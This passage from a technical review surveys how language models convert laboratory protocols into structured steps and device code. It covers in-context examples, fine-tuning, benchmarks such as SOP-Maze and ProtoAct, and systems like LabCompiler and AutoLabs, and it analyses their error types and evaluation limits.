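Lin and colleagues don't report a test of APEX without its example pairs, so evidence about what such examples contribute must come from other work. A pair could teach a model how to lay out the answer, which names to use, how finely to divide the steps, or something about the procedure itself.

### What examples convey

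Most research on this question uses classification, where a model reads a text and answers with a label such as "positive" or "negative". *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) summarises early studies, which found that examples convey the set of possible answers, the kind of input to expect and the format of the prompt, as well as which answer goes with which input. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an intuitive explanation. A model learns a lot about solving problems in training, but it has so many possible outputs that it struggles to select the right one for an unfamiliar task. Examples steer it towards the right kind of answer.

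If that is right, examples mostly help a model use what it learned in training. One way to test this is with examples that contradict that training. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), some prompts reversed the labels, so that a favourable review counted as "negative" and an unfavourable one as "positive". Small models could not learn to answer with the labels swapped. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which the labels in the examples override what the text means. Whether examples override prior knowledge therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. A laboratory whose practice differs from the textbook can't assume that one example will override what the model learned in training, or that the model will stop copying the example when it no longer applies.

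Correct examples can make a model perform worse. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* describes an experiment that changes only the inputs of some examples, keeping their answers correct and in the same order. Performance can drop when those inputs are unlike the new case, because the model misjudges what kind of situation it is in. This may be why the choice of examples matters so much. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that this choice is the most important factor in how well in-context learning works, though the order of the examples and the wording of the prompt also matter.

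Instructions and documents provide more of the content than examples do. *CL-bench* includes 471 tasks in which a model has to carry out a procedure described in its prompt. One task requires the model to convert operators' plain-language instructions into strict pseudocode and explain its choices. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements from this benchmark back to the prompts. The prompts stated 71.6% of them outright, while only 2.0% were implicit in an example. These figures describe how experts wrote the prompts, so they don't show how well models learn from each source. But models that fail these tasks seem to have nearly all the information they need, since only 0.4% of the requirements could not be derived from the prompt. Twelve methods for improving performance also gained little over giving the model the full text.

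### Turning synthesis paragraphs into actions

Chemistry has the closest published equivalent to writing a plan from an SOP. A model reads a paragraph describing how chemists made a compound and converts it into a list of actions such as "add", "filter" and "wash", each with its materials and conditions. *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures* (Vaucher et al., 2020) introduced the task and a model trained specifically for it.

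In *ChemActor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of turning a procedure paragraph into a list of actions, using 790 procedures from the ChemTrans dataset. They gave GPT-3.5 no examples, three random examples, or the three examples most similar to the new paragraph. They also fine-tuned a small open model, which they call ChemActor. The table shows how closely each method's actions matched the reference list, how closely they matched when materials and conditions counted too, and how many lists were entirely correct.

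| Method | Actions | Actions with details | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, 3 random examples | 67.0 | 37.5 | 4.9% |
| GPT-3.5, 3 similar examples | 70.5 | 45.1 | 6.7% |
| ChemActor | 85.1 | 68.3 | 31.9% |
| ChemActor with extra generated data | 89.0 | 76.9 | 36.4% |

Three random examples raised the score for actions from 4.5 to 67.0. They described other reactions, so the model can't have learned the steps of the new one from them. It probably learned the names of the actions and the layout of the list, and found the steps in the paragraph. Choosing similar examples instead added another 3.5 points for actions and 7.6 for actions with details, so similarity seems to help more with the details. Without examples, a chat version of GPT-3.5 scored higher for actions, at 35.5, but it gained less from them. It reached 58.0 with random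 examples and 62.3 with similar ones.

The percentage of entirely correct lists understates how accurate the models are on individual actions. ChemTrans lists contain about nine actions on average, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes were independent, 6.7% correct lists would correspond to about 74% accuracy per action, and 36.4% to about 89%. Chemistry students rated each list from 0 to 10, and ChemActor's average was equivalent to 6.6, even though fewer than a third of its lists matched the reference exactly.

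But a high score doesn't guarantee a complete procedure. The 16 action types in ChemTrans don't include stirring, venting or putting on protective equipment. Examples from this dataset would teach a model to omit these steps even when the source paragraph includes them.

The reference lists can also be wrong. In one example from a second dataset, OpenExp, chemists heated a mixture for 3 hours, let it cool, left it at room temperature for 16 hours and then poured it onto ice and water. The reference list omits the heating and has them stir the mixture for 3 hours, then add water over 16 hours. ChemActor's list was identical, so it would get a perfect score. Another model generated OpenExp's references, so a model trained on them learns to reproduce that model's mistakes.

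### More examples, or fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning large language models for chemical text mining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) increased the number of examples in the prompt from 6 to 60, using a different dataset. The 60 examples included every type of action at least once and nearly filled the space available. With them, GPT-4 got 32.7% of the action sequences entirely right.

Fine-tuning worked much better. With 1,060 hand-annotated examples, GPT-3.5 reached 63.6%, and Mistral, a much smaller open model, reached 64.8% after 8 minutes of training on four graphics processors. Expanding the training set to 14,168 examples, many of them variations on the originals, raised GPT-3.5 to 69.0%.

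The comparison shows what each approach could achieve at the time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models learned from at least 17 times as many examples as GPT-4 had in its prompt. The gap was smaller on easier tasks. Even prompted models did reasonably well when they only had to list the chemicals named in a paragraph. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of action lists to having to transform the text, while the other tasks only require copying information from it.

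Adding training data can make a model less accurate. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues added 300 random OpenExp examples to ChemActor's training set, the share of the model's lists that were entirely correct fell from 31.9% to 30.2%. Adding 300 examples chosen to differ from the existing ones raised it slightly, to 32.4%.

These results come from GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4, which could read only about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Current models can read far more and are much more capable, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning has probably narrowed. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, recommends starting without examples in the prompt for most tasks that extract data from papers. It suggests fine-tuning when a laboratory needs to run the model very often, or when the model lacks specialized knowledge or doesn't follow a required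 style. Fine-tuning can work very well on large, uniform collections of documents. In *Extracting structured data from organic synthesis procedures*, a small model fine-tuned on patents filled in about 92% of individual data fields correctly.

### Corrections that an agent stores and reuses

A laboratory can build up examples from corrections instead of collecting them in advance. Vriza, Prince and colleagues did this with two instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois (*Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, 2025). One is a beamline, a station where scientists study samples with a narrow X-ray beam. The other is a robot arm that makes thin films by spreading liquid polymer over a flat piece of material called a substrate.

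The agents write code to operate the instruments. Their prompts list the available commands with a short description of each. For the robot, the prompt also includes a map of where the vials and substrates are. Vriza and colleagues left out the robot's ready-made routines, so the model had to build each procedure from basic movements.

When a user corrects the code or explains how to do something, a background agent decides whether the advice is worth keeping. If so, the agent generalizes the advice and stores it in a database, paired with the kind of task it applies to. For a new task, software looks up the most similar pairs and adds them to the prompt. This is in-context learning from a growing set of examples. LabCompiler's memory of past repairs works similarly.

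Vriza and colleagues tested the robot on moving a vial to a clamp (8 steps), moving a substrate to the coating station (10 steps), and making a complete film using settings from a research paper (25 steps). The table compares each model before and after teaching by the average percentage of steps its code would complete before the first failure.

| Model | Vial, 8 steps | Substrate, 10 steps | Film, 25 steps |
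|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 → 100 | 57.5 → 100 | 24 → 64 |
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 77.5 → 100 | 33 → 100 |
| Claude 3.5 | 50 → 100 | 70 → 100 | 35 → 100 |
| o3 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 68 → 100 |

Several of the early failures involved a missing critical step. To transfer a substrate, the robot carries it with one vacuum tool, switches on a second vacuum at the coating station to hold it there, and then switches off the first. In three of its four trials, all using the same prompt, GPT-4o left out the vacuum at the coating station, so nothing would have held the substrate in place. It included the step in the fourth trial, where a slightly reworded prompt asked for the same thing. GPT-4o could evidently write the step without being taught it, but whether it did depended on the wording.

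GPT-4o-mini made a similar mistake with the vial, opening the robot's gripper without first closing the clamp. In three of its four attempts at the film, o3 listed all 25 steps but tried to uncap the vial while nothing was holding it. Those plans scored 100% on a separate measure of completeness.

Teaching fixed nearly all of these problems. But the models were tested on the same tasks before and after, so the improvement shows that they could reuse a correction and is weaker evidence that they could apply it to a new procedure. Vriza and colleagues say that new instruments and procedures may have to be taught before the agents can run them unsupervised. The four trials also provide less evidence than they seem to, because three of them repeated the same prompt at a temperature of 0.

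Corrections did less to help models interpret images. In the hardest beamline task, a model had to compare two images, find a particle that was both bright and isolated, and move the beam to it. After teaching, GPT-4o-mini used the right command but still chose the wrong place, and Claude 3.5 didn't improve. GPT-4o failed all four trials before teaching and chose the right particle in two of four afterward, so corrections may help a little. The o3 model needed no teaching for any of the beamline tasks. *EAA* (2026), which describes a more recent beamline agent, still lists image understanding as one of the remaining gaps.

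### Following a long written procedure

A planning agent also has to follow the SOP in its prompt, which may be long and full of conditions. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with procedures from Meituan, a Chinese company whose services include food delivery and restaurant bookings. The benchmark has 397 tasks from 23 business situations, such as changing a reservation or handling a complaint. Each prompt contains a procedure, the customer's input and the required output format. The procedures average about 5,000 tokens.

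A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.2, and anything else scores 0. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, scored 46 out of 100. It got about a third of the tasks right, and the rest of its score came from correctly formatted wrong answers. As in the chemistry tests, models got the format right much more often than the content.

The most common type of error, which Wang and colleagues call "route blindness", is taking the wrong branch of a procedure or skipping part of it. In long procedures, models often jumped ahead because they wrongly treated the preconditions for a later step as already met. Reasoning models made this mistake too, and checking their own work didn't reveal it.

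To find out why, Wang and colleagues simplified some of the tasks. In one set, they kept the whole procedure but asked about only one of its rules. Accuracy rose sharply, and cutting the procedure down to the relevant part made little further difference. So the models could usually apply a single rule, even with a lot of irrelevant text around it, but had trouble applying many rules at once. Similarly, Claude Opus 4 got 40% of one set of time calculations right within the full task, but 90% when asked about them directly.

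Some of this should carry over to laboratories. A model that wrongly assumes a customer has confirmed a booking could also wrongly assume that a chamber is at atmospheric pressure. At Argonne, o3 made this kind of mistake when it uncapped a vial that nothing was holding. Laboratory SOPs can also contain exceptions to general rules, and models in SOP-Maze tended to follow the rule and overlook the exception.

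The scores themselves apply less well to laboratory procedures. Many of the errors came from sarcasm, interruptions and customers changing their minds, which don't appear in a written SOP. Some of the business procedures had dozens of possible outcomes, whereas the etching procedure in APEX is a single sequence of eight steps. Wang and colleagues also chose situations where Meituan's staff were already having trouble with language models, so the benchmark is harder than typical business use. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

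### Training on protocols

In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Thoth to write biology protocols. They collected more than 23,000 published protocols and kept about 12,000 after cleaning. They then used GPT-5 to build a dataset called SciRecipe from these protocols. Its tasks include planning, troubleshooting and scaling experiments, and answering safety questions.

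Thoth first writes out its reasoning. It then lists the steps in a structured form, each with one action and its objects and conditions, and rewrites the steps as ordinary instructions. It ends with a note on safety precautions.

Thoth is a fairly small model, with about 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained it on protocol texts, then on worked answers in this format, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes protocols and receives a reward for good ones. The reward compares each protocol with a published reference:

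$$\text{reward} = r_{\text{scale}} \times r_{\text{semantics}}$$

The first factor measures whether the protocol has the right number of steps. If the number differs from the reference by $d$, and the steps aren't too wordy, then

$$r_{\text{scale}} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi d}{2M}\right)$$

where $M$ is 60% of the number of steps in the reference, rounded down. The factor falls to zero when $d$ reaches $M$. The second factor gives 1 point for having the actions in the right order, and up to 1.5 points for matching the objects and conditions of each step. A protocol gets no reward at all if a section is missing or the written instructions don't match the structured steps.

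This reward penalizes omissions only lightly. Suppose the reference has ten steps, and the model omits the first but gets everything else right. $M$ is 6, so the first factor is $\cos(\pi/12)$, or about 0.97. The model keeps the full point for order because the remaining steps are still in the right sequence. The score for objects and conditions is averaged over the matching steps, so the missing step barely affects it. The protocol earns about 95% of the maximum reward. Swapping two different actions would reduce the reward by at least 40%, because the model would lose the point for order.

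Sun and colleagues argue that laboratories sometimes repeat or omit steps, but that a protocol in the wrong order is invalid. That is reasonable for many biology protocols, where an omitted step may be optional, but it would be a poor assumption for a vacuum chamber, where omitting the venting step is as serious as doing it too late. The formula also treats all steps alike, so it penalizes forgetting to vent no more than forgetting to label a tube.

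In tests on new protocols, Thoth averaged 52.1 across nine measures, compared with 34.3 for the small model it was built from, so training made a large difference. Its lead over the best general models was modest, as GPT-4o averaged 48.4 and DeepSeek-V3 48.2. The lead also varied by measure, from 5.5 points on matching the number of steps (53.0 against 47.5 for the best general models) to 1.5 points on the strictest measure of order (25.5 against 24.0 for GPT-4o).

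Thoth has an advantage because five of the nine measures are closely related to the reward it was trained on. GPT-5 averaged 32.8, less than the small untrained model, and did especially badly on the number of steps. Sun and colleagues say that reasoning models often write overly complex protocols. Some of the extra steps may be unnecessary, but the score doesn't distinguish them from useful ones, so a model that added a sensible check missing from the reference would lose points.

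Thoth also scored slightly higher than every general model on four measures of wording, which weren't part of its reward. When Sun and colleagues instead trained a version to match the wording of the references, it scored higher than Thoth on two of these measures, one only marginally, but its score for the number of steps fell from 53.0 to 44.5. The choice of reward therefore matters a great deal. Thoth's reward requires a safety note but doesn't cover its content, so a protocol with a careful warning about gloves and ventilation gets no more reward than one with a useless warning.

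## From written protocol to steps a person or machine can execute

A technician can follow the instruction "seal the plate" as written, but in a robotic laboratory, as *PRISM* (2026) points out, it may mean fetching the plate, carrying it to a sealing machine and running the machine. If a language model worked out these actions while writing code for the devices and the code did the wrong thing, it would be hard to tell whether the model had misread the protocol or misused the machine. Many systems therefore first write the protocol in an intermediate form that is more exact than prose but doesn't yet depend on particular equipment.

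### Protocols as pseudocode

An early intermediate form for biology protocols was pseudocode, which looks like a computer program but is meant to be read, not run. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) collected 100 public biology protocols averaging 12.5 steps. For each protocol, GPT-4 defined about ten functions, such as one for mixing, and rewrote the steps as about 17 lines of pseudocode that used them. Software sent the result back to GPT-4 if it wasn't valid code or a number had no unit.

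A laboratory scientist then compared every line with the original protocol. Of the 100 conversions, 59 needed no changes, 24 needed changes to one to three lines, and 17 needed more. The most common error was a missing unit, which would rarely stop a competent scientist. More seriously, GPT-4 sometimes dropped details from long technical steps or didn't explain what a mixture contained.

In the main test, a model received a protocol's title, a short description and the list of allowed functions, and had to rebuild the pseudocode. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both used between 86% and 91% of the functions in the reference pseudocode, but GPT-4 was better at putting them in order. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured the ordering by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's sequence of functions into the reference sequence, then dividing by its length.

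GPT-4 scored about 0.4, or four corrections for every ten steps, when the list of functions was already in roughly the right order. When the list was shuffled, its score worsened to about 0.7, and GPT-3.5's worsened from 0.5 to about 0.9. Much of the models' apparent skill at ordering steps therefore came from the order of the list.

The list of functions also shows which steps the protocol contains. A function for freezing a sample, for example, is a reminder to freeze it, so we can learn little from this test about whether a model would leave out a step when planning from a description alone.

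In an easier test, the model only had to choose the next function in a partly written protocol. GPT-4 was right 57% of the time when the list of functions was shuffled. An undergraduate in biomedical sciences, with unlimited time and internet access, got 55% of 32 questions right. Either the task is hard or several next steps were often reasonable.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also had GPT-4 use functions from existing protocols to write a new one for growing a common laboratory bacterium overnight and freezing it for storage. A scientist followed the new protocol, and the cells survived. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run of a very routine procedure.

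### How much a written step contains

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoAct*, worked out by hand what a robot would have to do to follow 22 cell-culture protocols. The 103 written steps became 910 subtasks, nearly nine per step, each a single physical action such as drawing up liquid or closing a lid. The breakdown also included 258 preconditions, which Liu and colleagues call monitoring conditions, such as a waiting period being over.

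ProtoAct produces the same kind of breakdown automatically. Software searches two of the annotated protocols for passages similar to the new one and adds those passages to the prompt as worked examples. The model first writes the monitoring conditions and subtasks in ordinary language, so a person can check them. It then translates them using a fixed set of 30 actions and four types of condition, each with required fields such as volume or speed.

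On the other 20 protocols, seven models scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 for choosing the right actions, with penalties for both missing and extra ones. GPT-5.3 ordered the actions best, but its sequences would still have needed corrections amounting to 9% of the reference sequence. These protocols average about 44 actions, so that is roughly four corrections each, and a robot might get stuck at any of those errors.

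Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Max with parts of the system removed one at a time. The model got noticeably worse at identifying monitoring conditions without the worked examples, and worse at naming actions and filling in their fields without the fixed set of actions. In the chemistry tests described earlier, examples mainly taught models the format. ProtoAct's fixed set of actions already sets the format, which may be why its examples help more with conditions that the protocol leaves unstated.

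A separate checking stage looks for missing actions or values, steps in the wrong order, and several actions merged into one. It relies on the user's notes on what matters in the experiment. In one protocol, it restored an unstated transfer before the centrifuge step but left out removing the washing liquid. When the model was also given worked examples, it included both steps.

A robot can still fail to carry out a correct subtask. Liu and colleagues trained two robot-control models on five simulated tasks based on ProtoAct's subtasks. The better one picked up a tube in 95 of 100 attempts, but took out a Petri dish in only 66.

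### LabCompiler's two graphs

LabCompiler, from Li and colleagues, tries to repair a protocol before translating it. It then builds two graphs, which are sets of operations with links showing which ones must come first and where the materials go.

A language model writes the first graph from the protocol. Each operation in the graph lists its materials, containers, amounts and conditions, the operations it depends on, and the exact sentence it came from, but doesn't name a machine. If the protocol doesn't give a value, the model leaves it blank instead of inserting a default. An instruction such as "build a standard curve" becomes a note about analysis because it involves no physical handling.

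Fixed rules then turn this into a second graph, which uses 26 standard actions, including liquid transfer, incubation, centrifugation and plate reading. The rules also standardize units and split compound instructions.

For example, in one protocol the user adds 100 µL of blue dye to each of the 17 occupied wells of a plate. The first graph represents this as one operation with one source, 17 targets and a volume. The second graph splits it into 17 liquid transfers, each of which moves 100 µL from the dye supply to one target and keeps a link to the original operation. The targets are still only labels, which LabCompiler later assigns to real wells on a real machine.

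Writing out the transfers makes the plan easier to check. The instruction doesn't state a total, but 17 transfers of 100 µL use 1.7 mL of dye, so a tube containing 1.5 mL would run out after 15 wells.

The example also shows how an error of interpretation differs from an error in code. If the model had counted only 16 of the 17 occupied wells, the rules would have produced 16 valid transfers, the code would have run, and one sample would have received no dye. Testing the code would not have revealed the problem. If the model had found all 17 wells but the code had set a pipette with a 1 mL limit to draw up all 1.7 mL at once, a check against the machine's limits would have caught the error.

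Li and colleagues tested the representation on 50 protocols, using two language models as judges. The final graph scored 96.4 out of 100 for including the right operations, 96.2 for keeping their details and 94.6 for keeping the relations between them. Rewording the protocols, reordering their content or changing their units made little difference.

The first graph seems worth the extra work. When Li and colleagues had the model write the standard actions directly, the three scores fell to between 85 and 89. The graphs also became less consistent when the wording changed, and the score for keeping the same relations fell from 98.2 to 83.2.

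The 26 actions suit work with liquids and plates. None covers venting a chamber, checking a vacuum or putting on gloves. The closest is an action for working under stated environmental conditions, which LabCompiler can assign to a glovebox. The graph might keep "wear gloves" as a detail of another operation, but a later step would have no standard action to depend on. Li and colleagues say the set can be extended.

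### Assigning work to devices and people

Before choosing machines, LabCompiler groups actions that one machine could perform in a row on the same sample, such as adding a liquid and mixing it. A wait, or a measurement that affects later steps, can start a new group. Grouping helps because the best machine for one action may be a poor choice for the next. In a test on 50 protocols, grouping raised the share of correct assignments from 61.2% to 72.9%.

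LabCompiler then searches a list of 45 devices for one that can handle the whole group. The device has to support the exact settings as well as the type of action. If LabCompiler finds none, it gives the group to a person, with instructions. For example, one centrifuge on the list runs at up to 4,200 revolutions per minute (rpm), but for no less than 60 seconds. Another can run for a single second, but only at up to 3,000 rpm. Neither can do a 30-second spin at 4,000 rpm, so that job would go to a person.

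For groups assigned to machines, LabCompiler writes code for the chosen device and checks it, using a simulator where one is available. Li and colleagues tested the whole process on 100 protocols, which experts had divided into 643 groups, 376 for machines and 267 for people. The table compares LabCompiler with two general models that did the same job directly.

| System | Correct assignment | Executable device code | Code fidelity (out of 100) |
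|---|---|---|---|
| LabCompiler | 74.7% | 63.3% | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2% | 48.2% | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 50.4% | 46.4 |

LabCompiler uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On its own, that model got only 47.7% of assignments right, and only 29.4% of its code was executable. Assigning every group to a person would have been right about 42% of the time. So most of LabCompiler's performance on this test comes from the structure around the model.

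Code fidelity measures whether the code still carries out the intended experiment. Groups with no executable code score zero, which lowers LabCompiler's average to 53.8. Dividing each system's score by its share of groups with executable code gives averages for working code of about 85 (LabCompiler), 88 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 92 (Claude Opus 5). LabCompiler leads overall because it produces working code for more groups, though that code is, if anything, slightly less faithful. The general models may have succeeded mainly on the easier groups, which would raise their averages.

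"Executable" means only that the code passed the checks available for its device. Li and colleagues measured no wet-lab outcomes, so these results don't show that the experiments would work. OpenAI and Anthropic have newer models, which may do better than the two in the table.

### An agent that assumes instead of asking

LabCompiler starts from a written protocol, but users may give only a sentence or two. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that turns requests this short into protocols for EOS, software that schedules and runs laboratory instruments.

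The agent's prompt lists the tasks the laboratory can perform, the settings each task accepts, the available devices, the limits on shared resources, and the protocol so far. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, writes a list of tasks with their settings and dependencies. EOS checks the list for problems such as nonexistent devices or values outside the permitted range, and returns all the errors together for the agent to fix. The user sees the protocol as a diagram and can edit it directly.

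The largest test used a simulated laboratory that mixes colours. Across four requests and 65 trials, the agent produced a correct protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time. Both failures were on a request that also required a program to search for the best settings. In one, the program was missing a line. In the other, the protocol left out a critical step, fetching a beaker before mixing the colours, but evidently still passed the automatic checks. The 97% is a fairly narrow result, because all 65 trials used the same simulated laboratory and 35 of them repeated one request.

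Angelopoulos and colleagues then asked the agent to recreate three procedures from a robotic chemistry platform at the University of British Columbia. They gave it descriptions of the platform's devices and tasks, but not the original code. The agent got the two shorter procedures right on the first attempt. The third had 15 tasks and searched for good conditions for purifying a compound by crystallization. The agent's first version was close, but it optimized only for yield, whereas the original also optimized for purity and the removal of impurities. It also varied the shaking speed, which the original kept fixed.

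The request hadn't said what to aim for. When the agent had a tool for asking questions, it noticed the gap and asked.

In the simplest test, the agent had to weigh a vial. The laboratory's description included irrelevant equipment, such as a centrifuge, a hot plate and a pH meter. In all ten trials, the agent ignored these and chose the right tasks. But it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this as an example of the agent's main type of error, making assumptions instead of asking the scientist. They still counted all ten protocols as correct.

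Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the weighing. If an empty balance reads 5 mg, every vial will read 5 mg too heavy, and nothing in the protocol or the results will look wrong. But if the user weighs the vial before and after filling it and subtracts, the error cancels out. The one-sentence request didn't say what the weight was for, so the agent lacked the information to tell which case applied. A tool for asking the user questions solves this only if the model detects that it is making an assumption.

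### Self-checking in AutoLabs

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a description of a chemistry experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that dispenses liquids and powders. It converses with the user before writing anything. A supervisor agent handles the conversation and passes work to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, choose steps such as heating and stirring, and write the final procedure.

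Another agent checks the result in one of two ways. In a guided check, it works through seven points, such as whether the units are consistent and whether heating steps allow enough time. In an unguided check, a reasoning model reviews the whole procedure for mistakes, up to five times.

*AutoLabs* (2025) reports tests of 20 versions of the system on five experiments, with ten runs each. The tests used two models that are now old, GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini. The version that chose steps best used o3-mini as a single agent with guided checks, and scored 0.87 out of 1. The equivalent version with several agents was the most accurate on amounts, with a typical error of about 3% of the range of correct values.

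Guided checks mainly improved the steps, and unguided checks mainly improved the amounts. The improvement in amounts may have had little to do with the type of check, because the unguided reviewer was always a reasoning model. Using reasoning models throughout also cut errors in amounts by 75% with a single agent and 83% with several agents.

One mistake shows why reasoning helped so much. An experiment called for battery electrolytes with up to 1% ethylene carbonate, which the robot would add as a ready-made 1% solution. To make 500 µL with 0.4% ethylene carbonate, the robot needs 2 µL of the pure substance or 200 µL of the solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as if it were pure, so the robot would add only 2 µL of it. The sample would then contain a hundredth of the intended amount, even though the procedure had all the right steps in the right order.

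AutoLabs also left out steps, especially stirring, capping vials and cooling samples after heating. A systems engineer who knew the robot well worked with AutoLabs to correct its procedures, and the results improved on most experiments. But the engineer overlooked some of the omissions, including missing stirring commands, despite having designed the test experiments. People checking a procedure may pay more attention to the chemicals than to handling steps such as stirring.

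The user tests also suggest that asking questions helps an agent only if the person answering knows more than the model. In the automated tests, software answered every question by telling AutoLabs to use its best judgment. When three of the developers, who were not chemists, answered instead, the procedures for the simple and moderately difficult experiments became less accurate.

Past procedures may be a better source for routine steps. When the developers of AutoLabs added three similar experiments to the prompt, one version's score for steps such as heating and stirring rose from 0.49 to 0.63 on the hardest experiment. Scores for these steps improved little on the other experiments. The engineer recommended also giving AutoLabs the standard operating procedures for each instrument.

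### Which errors come from interpretation and which from code

AutoLabs generates the robot's file mostly with fixed rules rather than having a language model write it, and its developers say the rules reliably produce accurate files. The model still supplies some of the information, including the density of each chemical, so a wrong density would produce a valid file with the wrong volumes.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, tested this division of labour on 30 manuals for ELISA kits, which measure substances such as proteins in the small wells of a plate. A language model reads each manual and separates the steps for a person from those for a robot. Fixed rules then turn the robot's steps into commands. An instruction to wash the plate four times becomes 34 commands, and an instruction to read it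 becomes 12.

Using rules to turn GPT-5's reading of the manuals into commands was faster and more accurate than having GPT-5 write the commands itself. GPT-5's own commands violated requirements for changing pipette tips, used the wrong coordinates or put actions in the wrong order. With the rules, essentially all the remaining errors came from GPT-5's reading of the manuals.

The comparison somewhat favours the rules because, as Choi and colleagues describe it, the reference commands are what the rules produce from a structured protocol. If the protocol is read correctly, the rules' output would match the reference almost automatically, while GPT-5 could lose points for a different sequence that also worked.

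Some models misread manuals far more often than others. With the same rules, accuracy was 0.998 for GPT-5, 0.93 for GPT-4.1, about 0.4 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.07 for GPT-4.1-nano. Having Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the output raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy to between 0.7 and 0.8. Reviews by GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick hardly helped, because those models approved too much of the output.

LabCompiler shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its graphs score around 95 for fidelity to the protocol, but it assigns a quarter of the groups incorrectly and produces no working code for more than a third of the groups meant for machines. One likely reason is that LabCompiler has to choose among 45 devices with different limits. Choi and colleagues wrote rules for one robot and one family of experiments, so engineers had already settled most questions about the equipment. The scores also measure different things,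 and a graph can get a high average while missing an important operation.

Some errors occur when an agent turns its interpretation of a protocol into inputs for code. In one AutoLabs experiment, the agent had to find the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution. It chose the right function but entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". The function takes the percentage from the name, so it returned the wrong concentration. Because the function worked as designed, separate tests of its code and of the agent's understanding of the protocol could have missed the mistake.

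## Can models notice and restore a missing step?

If a protocol says to incubate a sample at 4 °C when it should say 37 °C, a reader who knows what the sample needs can find the mistake from that line alone. But suppose a protocol goes straight from labelling cells to washing them, without a step to quench (stop) the labelling reaction. Every written step is correct, so a reader can notice the gap only by working out what state the cells should be in before washing and checking whether an earlier step put them in that state.

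The reader also has to decide whether a missing step matters. Every written procedure leaves out many details, such as the clean flasks and supports a chemist needs before dividing a mixture. Someone who treated every unstated action as an error would report dozens of errors in a good protocol.

### A benchmark of damaged protocols

To test how well LabCompiler repairs protocols before translating them, Li and colleagues took biology protocols from SciRecipe, the dataset that Sun and colleagues built for training Thoth, and put one error into each. There are four classes of error:

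- deleting a critical step
- making an instruction vague, for example by changing "500 µL of PBS" (a salt solution) to "an appropriate amount of buffer"
- replacing a value or reagent with an incompatible one
- making two distant steps disagree, for example about the number of samples

Each deletion removes one whole operation that sets up something a later step uses. The other steps keep their wording and order but are renumbered where necessary, so that a jump from step 4 to step 6, for example, doesn't reveal the deletion.

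Li and colleagues kept 2,400 of about 4,000 candidates. They set aside 400 for LabCompiler to learn from and used the other 2,000 (500 per class) as a test set. Five reviewers with doctorates and laboratory experience checked a fifth of the test protocols. A second test set has 259 real errors from protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts found and corrected these errors, keeping only cases with one clear main defect.

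A model has to name the class of error and repair the protocol. A repair scores 2 if it fully fixes the problem and is scientifically consistent with the reference correction, 1 if it has a minor omission or inaccuracy, and 0 if the problem remains or the repair introduces a serious new error. The language models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score every repair, and the average of their scores is converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

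Eight biologists also scored 30% of the responses without knowing which model had written them. Their average scores were within 1.8 points of the judges' averages. This supports the averages in the table below, but doesn't show how often the biologists and the judges agreed on individual repairs. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of errors named correctly and the second is the repair score.

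| Error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted critical step | 79.6 / 39.0 | 78.4 / 38.9 | 93.8 / 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 48.2 / 26.8 | 47.4 / 25.3 | 64.2 / 35.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 72.6 / 52.6 | 79.4 / 61.2 | 85.6 / 63.9 |
| Steps that disagree | 48.4 / 55.3 | 54.4 / 56.2 | 66.8 / 72.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol recognized about four in five deletions as missing steps, but its repairs scored only 39.0. That score includes partial credit, so it isn't the percentage of protocols fixed. At most 39% of the ratings were full marks, and at least 22% were zeros.

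To recognize a deletion, a model only has to notice that something is absent. To repair it, the model has to work out which operation is missing, where it goes, and what materials and conditions it needs, and the protocol may contain none of this. When two steps disagree, however, the protocol often still contains the correct version. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher on repairing these disagreements than on naming them, so it must have at least partly fixed some that it had misnamed.

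The naming scores may make models look better at detecting omissions than they are. A model that guessed at random among the four classes would be right 25% of the time, and one that defaulted to "missing step" would do well on deletions and badly on the other classes. Every test protocol contains an error, so the test can't measure how often a model reports a missing step in an intact protocol.

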